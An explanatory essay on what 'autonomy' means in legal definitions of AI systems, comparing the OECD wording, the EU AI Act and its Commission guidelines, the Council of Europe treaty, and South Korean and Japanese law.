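# What "autonomy" means in legal definitions of AI systems

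## What a legal definition of AI decides and where autonomy enters it

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the passage in a law or standard that determines which computer systems the text applies to. Many of these definitions, and many of the rules built on them, use the word "autonomy". The word appeals to lawmakers because autonomy can pose a problem for regulation, which ordinarily holds people responsible for what they control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, describes how a system that makes decisions and carries them out without human intervention can break the link between control and responsibility.

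The word "autonomy" raises concerns about predictability as well as control. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, emphasizes predictability. Developers cannot write explicit instructions for every situation a system might meet on the way to a complex goal, so they cannot always predict what it will do. Either concern can arise without the other, which is one reason "autonomy" has come to mean several different things in law.

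### Scope and duty

A law's scope is the set of cases it applies to. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes what a law regulates from whom it regulates, where it applies and when. A definition of AI determines what the law regulates. It can wrongly cover systems that need no regulation, such as a program that plays games, or leave out systems that do need it. Schuett's example of the second error is a definition that counts only machines that achieve their goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

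A system can meet a legal definition of AI and still face few legal duties. The clearest example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, but the "vast majority" of those systems will face no requirements under it. The Act reserves its heavier duties for high-risk AI systems, those in certain listed products or uses. It also bans a few practices and requires transparency about some others, such as generating images with AI.

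The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, sets out three questions in order: whether a product is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, and whether that purpose falls within one of the Act's lists. A database that finds every customer who bought a given product last month is not an AI system, so the later questions don't arise. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system, but filtering spam is not a listed use. A tool that ranks job applicants is also an AI system, and recruitment is a listed use, so its maker has to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others.

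"No requirements" slightly overstates the case, because everyone who supplies an AI system or uses one professionally must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk. This duty is in the text of the Act as amended in July 2026, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same amendments delayed the high-risk duties. These now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, although the definition has applied since February 2025.

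This separation bears on an argument against defining AI in law at all. Schuett reviewed existing definitions, found them vague and far too broad, and concluded that lawmakers should instead name the risky techniques, applications and capabilities directly. The objection to breadth is strongest when meeting the definition is enough to trigger heavy duties. Under the AI Act, a later stage determines most duties, so the maker of a game-playing program that meets the definition takes on few. Vagueness is a problem under either design, because a company that cannot tell whether it has an AI system cannot tell whether the law applies to it.

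### Three places for one word

Lawmakers can use autonomy in the definition of AI, in the rules that sort covered systems by risk, or in the duties that follow. The AI Act uses it in all three.

In the definition, autonomy helps decide whether the Act applies. It is also one of many factors in sorting systems and models by risk, though it is not enough by itself to decide the category. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page, which reproduces the official text, lists eleven criteria for doing so. One is the extent to which a system "acts autonomously", together with the possibility for a human to override a decision that may lead to harm. A similar criterion applies to general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots, some of which fall into a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". When the Commission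 decides whether to place a model in that tier because of its capabilities or impact, it must consider the model's level of autonomy alongside its size, training computation and number of users, according to the annex on the Future of Life Institute site.

Autonomy helps determine how much a company has to do to meet its legal duties. Oversight measures for high-risk systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A hiring tool that sends rejections on its own would, other things equal, need stronger safeguards than one that gives a manager a ranking.

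A system either meets the definition or doesn't. The other two places require a judgement of how autonomous the system is, and the Act provides no scale for making it. A system with just enough independence to meet the definition may still count as barely autonomous when a company works out how closely people need to watch it.

### Three jobs for one phrase

Even within a definition, a phrase about autonomy can serve different purposes. For example, a ferry company that charges for bicycles would have to define "bicycle".

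- If its tariff reads "a pedal vehicle with two wheels and gears", then gears are a *necessary condition*. Every bicycle must have them, and a single-speed machine travels free.
- If it reads "a pedal vehicle that has two wheels or has gears", then gears are a *sufficient route*. A tricycle with gears pays because of the gears alone. The single-speed bicycle pays as well, because it has two wheels.
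- If it reads "a pedal vehicle with two wheels; bicycles differ in how many gears they have", then gears are a *descriptor*. The remark may help a passenger picture a bicycle, but it changes nobody's fare.

Now suppose the tariff reads "a two-wheeled pedal vehicle with varying numbers of gears". The owner of the single-speed bicycle argues that the vehicle must therefore have some gears. The purser replies that a varying number can be zero. Both readings are reasonable, and only the reason for the tariff or an official interpretation could settle which one applies.

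Legal texts on AI contain the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, treats autonomy as something that differs between AI systems, while the European Commission reads nearly the same words in the AI Act as a condition that every covered system must meet. A United States statute for the 2019 fiscal year instead makes performance in unpredictable conditions one of several ways to meet its definition.

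### Terms that sit close to autonomy

*Automation* is the functioning of a process or system without human intervention under specified conditions, as when a dishwasher runs its cycle. As bidt points out, "automated" properly describes an activity, such as driving, rather than a machine.

In the OECD and EU definitions, *inference* means working out from input how to generate outputs, and it includes deriving a model from data. A spam filter does this while its developers train it on emails people have labelled, and again when it classifies a new message.

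*Adaptiveness* is a system's ability to change its behaviour through learning. In the AI Act it refers to learning while the system is in use, and the Act can cover a system that lacks it. If the developers freeze the spam filter after training, it infers but does not adapt.

*Human oversight* covers the arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, override or stop a system. Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to notice their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Oversight depends on the setting as well as the software. Two hospitals can run the same program, one with a doctor checking every result and the other with nobody checking, so a test based on oversight can give a different result for each.

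### Five meanings of autonomy

The labels below are plain descriptions and not terms from the laws themselves.

| Meaning | What makes a system autonomous | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | It works, to some degree, without human involvement or intervention | A spam filter that sorts mail overnight |
| Unpredictable conditions | It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight | A delivery robot crossing a crowded square |
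| Goal-changing | It can change its own goal or domain of use without outside control | An imagined warehouse robot, built to move boxes, that takes up guarding the building unasked |
| Learning | It relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designer built in | A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to reappear |
| Task-bound | It does one named task without a person | A taxi with nobody at the wheel |

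Several of these can be true of one machine, and in an advanced robot they often are. Simpler machines show how different they are. bidt observes that fire alarms and airbags have acted without human control for a long time. When an airbag's sensors register a hard enough impact, it inflates within a fraction of a second, and no person approves the decision or could stop it. If autonomy means only independence, an airbag is highly autonomous.

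An airbag has no autonomy under the learning meaning, because engineers fix its trigger before the car leaves the factory and it does not learn from use. It also cannot choose a goal other than protecting the driver. A lawyer could argue either way about the unpredictable-conditions meaning, because the timing and angle of a crash are unpredictable but the airbag has only one response to a few signals. The airbag fits the task-bound meaning in a sense, because it does a single job on its own. Laws that use this meaning exclude it only because they name other jobs, such as driving or selecting a target.

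A program that flags possible tumours in medical scans is nearly the reverse case. It may have learned nearly everything it does from thousands of examples, which makes it highly autonomous if autonomy means learning. But if a radiologist reviews each scan before anyone acts on the flag, the program has little independence.

Few people would call the airbag artificial intelligence, so a drafter who defines autonomy as independence needs some way to exclude it. One way is to define autonomy more strictly, as bidt does by reserving the word for systems whose tasks are too complex for anyone to program their behaviour explicitly. This raises the hard question of how complex a task must be. The other way is to keep a broad definition of autonomy and add a separate test. The AI Act does this with inference, and its preamble excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. The airbag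 then falls outside the Act because it does not infer, and the autonomy requirement does little to exclude it.

### A shared ancestry

The variety of meanings is surprising given how few sources the definitions come from. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, focusing on the EU, the United States, China and international bodies. It traced most of the official definitions to a small group of texts, above all Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and the OECD's 2019 work.

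The textbook describes AI in terms of agents, which perceive their surroundings through sensors and act on them. An OECD expert group adopted this description in 2019 and named the book as its basis. In 2022 the international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, referred to the OECD's work in an annex, and in 2023 the United States standards agency, NIST, said it had adapted its definition from the OECD and ISO texts. The OECD and the EU also influenced each other. The definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Schuett quotes, did not mention autonomy. In November 2023 OECD members approved a revised definition, which the OECD had written with the EU's draft in mind. The final Act of 2024 then moved towards the OECD's wording.

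The definitions in this line inherited mostly the general picture of a system that takes in information and affects its environment, not the meaning of autonomy. In Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perceptions. The vacuum cleaner in the table is their example. The OECD's "varying levels of autonomy" concerns how far people are involved, and the ISO standard uses the word only for systems that can change their own goals or domain of use. Schuett finds that the same textbook heavily influenced the United States statute, which has yet another test. The definitions' common origin therefore explains why their wording is similar, but it is weak evidence that their drafters meant the same thing.

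The borrowing also changed the definition's purpose. According to the OECD (2024), the definition establishes what counts as an AI system under its own recommendation, which is not legally binding. Loose wording does little harm there. Sun and colleagues warn that such wording matters more once a binding law adopts it, because companies and courts then need to know exactly what the law covers.

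## The OECD treats autonomy as a way in which AI systems differ

In 2018 the OECD's member countries began work on a definition they could all accept. According to the OECD's post *What is AI?*, they decided at the outset to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. Ministers adopted the definition in May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles for governments and for the people who build and run AI. The OECD's governing council replaced the definition on 8 November 2023. In May 2024 it revised several of the principles but not the definition, so the 2023 wording is current.

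### The 2019 and 2023 wordings

| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
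| What it can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

An OECD post published soon after the change explains each edit. The drafters dropped "human-defined" because an objective can be implicit. For example, a self-driving system may follow traffic rules that protect lives, although nobody has programmed that objective into it. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly from human feedback on its answers. The drafters added "infers" to emphasize the role of input, and "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. They replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in that they receive a system's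 actions and send back input.

In the 2019 definition, autonomy already had its own sentence, after the one defining an AI system. The OECD later revised that sentence by removing "designed to operate with", putting "different" before "AI systems", and adding adaptiveness. According to the post, readers could take the old wording to describe a single system whose autonomy might change over time, which the OECD had not meant.

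Anyone who misread the sentence this way and used it as a test would have required each AI system to vary in its own autonomy. That test would have excluded a spam filter that runs the same way every day, while including a car that lets the driver switch between steering assistance and self-driving.

The old wording could also be read as requiring designers to give every AI system at least some autonomy, a reading the post does not discuss. The 2023 sentence makes this reading harder to defend because it compares systems that the previous sentence has already defined as AI systems. Similarly, saying that bicycles vary in their number of gears does not exclude single-speed bicycles. Autonomy is therefore a descriptor in the OECD's definition, and a system with little or no autonomy still qualifies as long as it infers outputs that can influence its surroundings.

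Lawyers usually assume that drafters put words into a definition for a reason. The sentence on autonomy excludes no systems, but it blocks the argument that a tool is not AI because a person watches it closely. That fits the rest of the Recommendation, in which the OECD asks for human oversight of AI systems and for ways to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. If close supervision took a system out of the definition, this advice would no longer apply to the people who followed it most carefully.

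There is little direct evidence of what the OECD intended. The post has a disclaimer that it gives its authors' opinions, and the official background note to the Recommendation lists the aims of the 2023 edits without mentioning autonomy. The case for the descriptor reading rests mainly on the sentence's grammar. Although the OECD replaced the 2019 phrase, others still use it or build on it. The EU kept "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" in the AI Act, and NIST adapted its definition from the 2019 text.

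### What the OECD means by autonomy

The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum on the new definition, as reproduced in *What is AI?*, describes autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. This is a little circular, since it uses autonomy to explain autonomy. It also sets no minimum degree, which further supports reading autonomy as a way in which AI systems differ.

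The independence meaning of autonomy is acting without human involvement. By adding "learn", the OECD also included something close to the learning meaning. The difference is that Russell and Norvig's definition depends on how far a system relies on what it has learned instead of on what its designer built in, while the OECD's depends on how far people took part in the learning. If engineers train a tumour detector on scans that radiologists have labelled one by one, and then freeze it, the detector is highly autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense, because nearly everything it does comes from learning. Under the OECD's definition, its learning adds little to its autonomy, because people were involved throughout.

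The word "or" in the OECD's definition means that a system can count as autonomous because it acts or because it learns. The OECD points out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, got the rules of the game from its engineers and found good moves largely by reasoning about future positions. If Deep Blue counts as autonomous, that is because it acts. A music recommender that keeps adjusting to a listener's taste may count because it learns. A regulator who is told only that a system is "highly autonomous" cannot tell whether to worry about its actions or its learning.

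The OECD also calls learning in use "adaptiveness", so the two halves of the closing sentence overlap. Adaptiveness excludes no system from the definition, but the OECD considers it highly significant for regulation. A developer may show that a system is safe at release, but later learning can invalidate that assurance. The developer would need assurance for every future version, under every possible course of incoming data, which is much harder than checking a system that stays the same. Automated tests at each update can reduce the problem, for instance by catching bias that develops in a system that was fair at first.

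The memorandum leaves it unclear when human involvement counts. The OECD notes that people can supervise a system at any stage, from design and data collection through testing to operation. One hospital program might be developed under human supervision and then run without it, while another might learn from raw data unsupervised and then have a doctor check every result. Both have some autonomy, but there is no way to say which has more, because the OECD gives no rule for weighing one stage against another.

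The word "can" adds a further difficulty because it refers to the software's capabilities, while delegation depends on the people who use it. If one hospital checks a program's results and another does not, someone grading the program's autonomy could defend giving it the same level in both, based on what the software can do, or different levels, based on what each hospital delegates to it.

The OECD holds that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development, even when those objectives are implicit. Autonomy in its definition therefore does not mean the ability to change one's own goals, and the drafters did not drop "human-defined" to concede that machines choose their own purposes. But the OECD also accepts that some systems set objectives for other systems, and that some develop implicit sub-objectives. For example, a delivery robot might come to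 treat a full battery as a goal because it can then deliver more parcels.

Even when an AI system's objective can be traced to a person, that person may not control that objective. The OECD says that when a system learns its objectives from training data, the engineer may not know what they are. It may still be sensible to hold the person responsible. The OECD states that responsibility ultimately rests with humans, but its definition deliberately does not settle who is liable for harm.

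### Decisions, recommendations and predictions

The memorandum also ranks the kinds of output by how much they leave for people to do. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, repeats the ranking. Decisions are the most autonomous, because the system affects its environment directly or directs someone or something else to do so. Predictions are the least autonomous, and recommendations presumably fall in between.

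For example, a driver-assistance system makes a prediction when it classifies part of its camera image as a pedestrian, and somebody still has to work out how to respond. If the system displays a warning to brake, it makes a recommendation, which the driver can ignore. If it applies the brakes itself, it makes a decision.

A single car can produce predictions, recommendations and decisions within a second, so the OECD's ranking applies to outputs rather than whole systems. Grading the car would require a further rule, such as using its most autonomous output, and the OECD does not supply one. Content, a category added in 2023, has no clear place in the ranking. The OECD describes it as technically a subset of the other three. Generated text could be a summary that leaves any action to the reader, or a list of instructions that another machine carries out, which fits the description of a decision.

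The ranking also covers only half of the OECD's definition of autonomy, because it considers how a system acts without human involvement but not how it learns. Suppose a forecasting model retrains itself every night on new data, with nobody checking, but only ever predicts the next day's demand for electricity. It learns with almost no human involvement, yet its predictions are the kind of output the ranking treats as least autonomous. The ranking is therefore a rough guide to how directly a system acts on the world, but a poor one to how much people still supervise the system as it changes.

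The same output can also belong to different categories depending on how an organization uses it. A score that estimates how well a job applicant will perform is a prediction when a manager reads it alongside the application. If the employer's software rejects everyone below a certain score, the combined system makes decisions, even though the scoring program has not changed.

### A broad definition that others may narrow

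If autonomy excludes no systems, only the rest of the definition can, and the OECD made the rest broad. It covers simple and complex systems, including those that learn from data and those whose knowledge and rules people write by hand. The OECD concedes that AI and other software lie on a continuum of features with no clear line between them, and that public opinion about which software counts as AI shifts. For example, many people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods.

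The OECD's definition is broad, and the organization advises that in practice "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor the definition" for a specific context. Some techniques raise particular concerns, such as bias and explainability in machine learning, and some uses, such as decisions about public benefits, raise more concern than others. Simple systems can also carry risk, so they are not exempt from scrutiny, but showing that they are safe may take less work.

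Because the definition is broad, a legislature that copies it into a statute has to add its own criteria to narrow it. It could limit the law to certain techniques or uses, or set a minimum level of autonomy. If a system escaped regulation whenever a person approved its outputs, companies would have a reason to hire people to approve them as a formality. A list of sensitive uses avoids this problem because a hiring tool on the list would be covered regardless of human oversight, but the list would include only the uses that lawmakers thought of.

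### How other governments adapted the wording

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU, put the OECD's definition into a 2024 treaty, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It changed hardly anything, and its closing sentence again has AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Autonomy is a descriptor here as well. The drafters had little need for anything stricter, because the treaty applies only to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and governments may match their measures to the risk. (Elsewhere the treaty requires governments to respect "individual autonomy", but that is the autonomy of people.)

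The Council of Europe (2024) says in an explanatory report that it borrowed the OECD's text partly to harmonise terminology. The report contrasts AI systems with simpler traditional software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This may draw the boundary in a different place from the OECD, which accepts rules written by people as one way to build an AI system and gives the example of a driving system with the rule that it must stop at a red light. The two bodies could probably agree that elaborate reasoning over handwritten rules is AI and that a short fixed routine is not. But neither can use autonomy to distinguish them, since a short routine can run for years without human intervention. The Council of Europe also acknowledges that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

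The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least three ratifications from member states.

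The EU has ratified the treaty and declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies by implementing the AI Act. According to the explanatory report, governments may specify the treaty's definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". The Commission reads the Act's definition as requiring some autonomy, so a system with none would fall within the treaty but outside the Act.

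There may be no such systems. A program that infers an output does at least that step without a person, so it arguably has a small degree of autonomy whatever its users do. Some systems would fall into the gap if a court or regulator decided that the Act requires more autonomy than that. Other EU law could then help fill the gap, as the declaration anticipates.

Legal writing tends not to mention this difference. The Council of Europe says in its handbook that the AI Act uses the same definition as the OECD. An academic article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the treaty's definition without its closing sentence and concludes that it aligns with the EU's. Omitting that sentence is reasonable if it is only descriptive, but readers then can't see that the treaty and the AI Act treat autonomy differently.

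South Korea moved autonomy into the sentence that defines an AI system. Its framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an AI system infers results such as predictions "for a given objective with various levels of autonomy and adaptability". The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* translates the autonomy phrase identically, so its vagueness probably doesn't come from the translation. Both translations are of the law as enacted in January 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) is responsible for a later version, dated two days before the act took effect, which still has its definitions in Article 2.

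The Korean definition looks like a blend of the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions. The "given" objective and "real" environment seem to come from the first, and inference and adaptability from the second. Because the definition lists autonomy among the things an AI system must have, a company could argue that a system with no autonomy falls outside the act. A regulator could reply that "various levels" sets no minimum.

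The regulator seems to have the stronger argument, because other words in the act already define an AI system. It must be based on AI, which the act describes as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement. The act also doesn't use autonomy to decide which systems are "high-impact". That category covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. A loan-scoring system can be high-impact even if a bank employee approves every loan.

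On this reading the Korean definition is very broad, as its critics complain. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, urges the National Assembly to narrow "AI system" to systems that create novel governance challenges. The objection is stronger for duties that apply to AI systems in general than for duties on high-impact systems, because the list of high-impact areas already partly limits which systems those duties cover.

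Japan's legal definition does not mention autonomy, although the OECD had revised its own definition partly to align with policy in the EU and Japan. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology, has been in force since 4 June 2025. It defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to replace the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means. The definition also includes the technology of information systems that use such technology to process input and output the result.

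The Japanese definition depends on which human ability a technology replaces, whether or not a person is still involved. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis performs a function of judgement even if a doctor makes every final decision. The definition's boundaries are at least as vague as the OECD's, since a pocket calculator also replaces an intellectual ability of sorts. This vagueness matters less, however, because the law mainly sets principles for promoting AI, provides for a national plan and establishes a strategic headquarters in the government.

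## The EU AI Act makes some independence from people a condition

The AI Act includes autonomy in the sentence that defines an AI system, whereas the OECD's 2023 text mentions it only in a closing remark about how such systems differ. Article 3(1) of the Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, which can affect physical or virtual surroundings. It describes these systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and adds that they "may exhibit adaptiveness" once they are in use.

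Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes, explains that AI systems act with "some degree of independence" from people and can run, at least in part, without anyone stepping in. Autonomy here means independence, and a system with none does not meet the definition. A system does not have to move between levels of autonomy, although the Act's autonomy phrase would require this if taken literally. The same misreading led the OECD to reword its own definition.

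The rest of the definition supports reading this as a requirement. It uses "may" for adaptiveness, so a system can lack that feature, but it doesn't use "may" for autonomy. The law firm Linklaters, however, argues in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that "varying" and "may" leave it uncertain which elements are mandatory and how much of each a system needs.

### How the phrase entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act defined AI as software that was developed with a method from an annexed list, such as machine learning or statistical approaches, and that generated outputs for objectives people had set. Autonomy appeared only in the preamble, as something AI systems can have to varying degrees. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, added autonomy to the definition by requiring that a system have "elements of autonomy". The European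 Parliament's June 2023 version used "varying levels of autonomy" instead, as in the OECD's 2019 text, and the final Act kept that wording.

This history supports both readings. A system with no element of autonomy would plainly have failed the Council's test, and lawmakers who move an idea from the preamble into a definition presumably expect it to have some effect. But the phrase they chose came from a text in which autonomy probably excluded nothing, and recital 12 also calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations. Autonomy is more likely to be a condition, because the recital refers to "some degree" of independence, whereas the OECD sets no minimum.

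### How much independence is enough

The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements and call autonomy "a necessary condition". Systems range from those in which a person operates every function by hand to those that work with no human involvement. Only systems designed to operate "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" fail the autonomy condition and so fall outside the Act.

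Very little software operates with no independence from people. A remote-controlled crane might, if every movement of the arm follows a movement of the operator's lever. The Commission's examples all meet the condition. One is a system that needs a person to enter its inputs by hand but generates the output by itself, without anyone controlling that output manually or having "explicitly and exactly specified" it. A translation program would qualify on this basis because no person chose the words it produced, even though someone has to paste in the text and may rewrite every line afterwards.

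Human review therefore does not exclude a system from the Act. Another of the Commission's examples is an expert system, a program that applies knowledge specialists have written down. It takes a person's input and produces a recommendation, and it meets the Act's condition of some independence from people even though somebody else decides what to do with the recommendation.

Eva Simon of Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, had asked for a result like this during the consultation on the guidelines. In *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act*, she argued that the autonomy phrase should cover every system that can influence decisions or environments, however autonomous it is, because a narrow reading could exempt systems that the Act should ban. The Commission kept autonomy as a condition but set the threshold so low that few systems could be exempt for lack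 of autonomy. It did not adopt Simon's other suggestion, to put more weight on whether a system's outputs can harm fundamental rights.

The Commission concludes that all systems with "some reasonable degree of independence of actions" meet the condition, although the word "reasonable" appears in neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues point out in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* that the Commission never specifies what a reasonable degree would be. A company could argue that its system has a little independence, but not a reasonable degree of it. This argument would probably fail, because the Commission says that a reasonable degree is enough, not that it is required.

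Rossi's team of lawyers and bioengineers at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa tested the definition on a powered artificial knee and ankle with three layers of control:

- The lowest layer adjusts the motor's current whenever the turning force it measures differs from the force required.
- The middle layer works out the required force in real time, using a model that the engineers trained on data from healthy people.
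- The top layer identifies what the user is doing, such as walking on level ground or climbing stairs. At the time of the study, a human operator still made this selection by hand.

To the user, the device hardly acts alone because it responds to the movement of the remaining limb, but to the engineer, it runs by itself once somebody has selected the type of movement. Rossi and colleagues conclude that each component can have its own level of autonomy, and that the Commission does not account for this.

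The gap probably matters little for the definition, because the middle layer generates commands that nobody specified, which gives the prosthesis some independence whatever the other layers do. It matters more where the Act's requirements depend on how autonomous a system is, as they do for human oversight. The degree of autonomy would matter here because the prosthesis is a medical device and the team expects it to be high-risk if it is an AI system.

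### Four uses of the word in one document

In the guidelines' passages on manual control, autonomy means independence from people, but the Commission also uses the word in three other ways. It describes the capacity to infer as "key to bring about" a system's autonomy, which makes autonomy a result of inference. It connects the phrase about autonomy with a system's ability to interact with its external environment. It also excludes some systems because their capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output" is limited.

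Two of the Commission's examples, a database search and a spam filter that its developers froze after training, show how much these uses differ.

| Use of "autonomy" | Database that lists last month's buyers of a product | Frozen spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from people (paragraphs 16 to 18) | Apparently yes: a person enters the query, but nobody writes the list | Yes |
| Product of inference (paragraph 15) | No: it follows fixed rules | Yes |
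| Interaction with the environment (paragraph 19) | Unclear: it returns a list and changes nothing else | Yes: it diverts messages |
| Adjusting output (paragraph 41) | No | Unclear: it responds to each new message but does not learn from it |

The last use is the hardest to interpret. Rossi and colleagues think it refers to self-learning. If that means learning while in use, the frozen spam filter does not qualify, although the Commission gives spam detection as an example of AI and treats learning after deployment as optional. Learning before deployment cannot be a general requirement either, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July 2026 amendments, has a data rule for high-risk systems developed without training AI models. "Adjust autonomously" may therefore mean only that a system responds to its input in a fairly sophisticated way,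 which has little to do with independence from people.

The Commission also seems to contradict the OECD, which ranks predictions as the least autonomous kind of output. In paragraph 54 the Commission writes that predictions "require the least human involvement". If autonomy is independence from human involvement, that would make predictions the most autonomous output.

The Commission and the OECD may be counting different people's involvement. A program can forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity without help, so producing a prediction takes little human involvement. But somebody usually has to act on the forecast before it has any effect, and the OECD counts that person's involvement. This doesn't fully explain the Commission's sentence, because the Commission describes a decision in paragraph 58 as the result of a fully automated process "without any human intervention", and no output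 can need less involvement than that. The sentence is at least as likely to be a drafting slip as a considered disagreement with the OECD.

### Whether inference does the sorting

Linklaters objects that most ordinary software would pass the autonomy test if a system only had to generate an output that nobody dictated. Most programs run automatically once somebody has written them. Word, which the firm used to write its article, needed no continuing intervention from Microsoft. The firm adds that some expert systems, which the Commission treats as autonomous, are just deterministic tools that follow rules. On this view, the autonomy test excludes almost no software, and whether software counts as AI depends on the separate requirement of inference.

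The airbag and a payroll program that runs every month are better examples than Word, because a person is closely involved in typing the article in Word, even if that person does not work for Microsoft.

The Commission in effect replies that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". If they always occurred together, software that does not infer would not be autonomous either, and the objection would fail.

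The claim is right that inference brings some independence, because a program that infers an output performs at least that step without a person. But a system can also have some independence without inferring, as the database does. The Commission places the database outside the definition as basic data processing, because it follows fixed rules without using AI techniques. Yet it takes a query that a person entered and returns a list that nobody wrote, which gives it some independence under paragraph 18.

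A defender of the Commission could argue that people specified the list exactly by writing the rules that produce it, so the database fails both tests. But the autonomy test would then depend on whether human rules determine the output, which is nearly the same as the inference test, since recital 12 excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the expert system is independent enough, since specialists may have written that system's rules.

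The objection is therefore largely right. The Act formally requires autonomy, but it is hard to find a system that would pass the inference test but fail the autonomy test. A company checking whether the Act covers its software should start with the inference test.

The inference test is also hard to apply. In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues, engineers from a German university and several companies, argue that any sufficiently complex rule-based system can count as inferring predictions or decisions. Rossi and colleagues raise a similar concern about control algorithms, most or all of which rely on inference in the engineering sense.

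Nolte and colleagues prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Under this definition, human knowledge does not completely define what an AI model does. The definition covers models that learn from data and expert systems that reason over a body of knowledge, but not systems that only apply predefined rules. It does not depend on human involvement during operation.

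Companies and civil society groups have also had trouble with the Act's wording more generally. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop conducted in autumn 2025, found broad support for the Act's aims but also significant concerns, including vague definitions.

### The software that the Commission excludes

The Commission describes four classes of software that fall outside the definition:

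- **Optimisation aids.** These speed up or approximate established mathematical methods. One example uses machine learning to approximate turbulence within a conventional weather simulation, and another allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing.** This includes database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that display sales without recommending how to improve them.
- **Classical heuristics.** These are experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, without having learned from data.
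- **Simple prediction.** A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average is outside the definition, as is one that estimates a shop's daily sales from past averages.

The Commission excludes these systems because they are simple, only improve computational performance, or use a long-established method. None of the exclusions depends on how much people are involved. The temperature program could run unattended for years, and the satellite system has to respond to network traffic in real time.

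Linklaters criticises these reasons. Excluding optimisation seems odd to the firm because many AI tools solve optimisation problems. It also thinks the weather exclusion depends on the software's purpose and not on its technology. The firm calls long use hardly a principled basis for deciding what AI is, though the Commission softens this criticism by treating long use only as an indication. Rossi and colleagues find the optimisation exclusion clear enough, but object that the Commission excludes simple prediction systems for their "performance" without setting a benchmark or saying whether the word means accuracy or behaviour.

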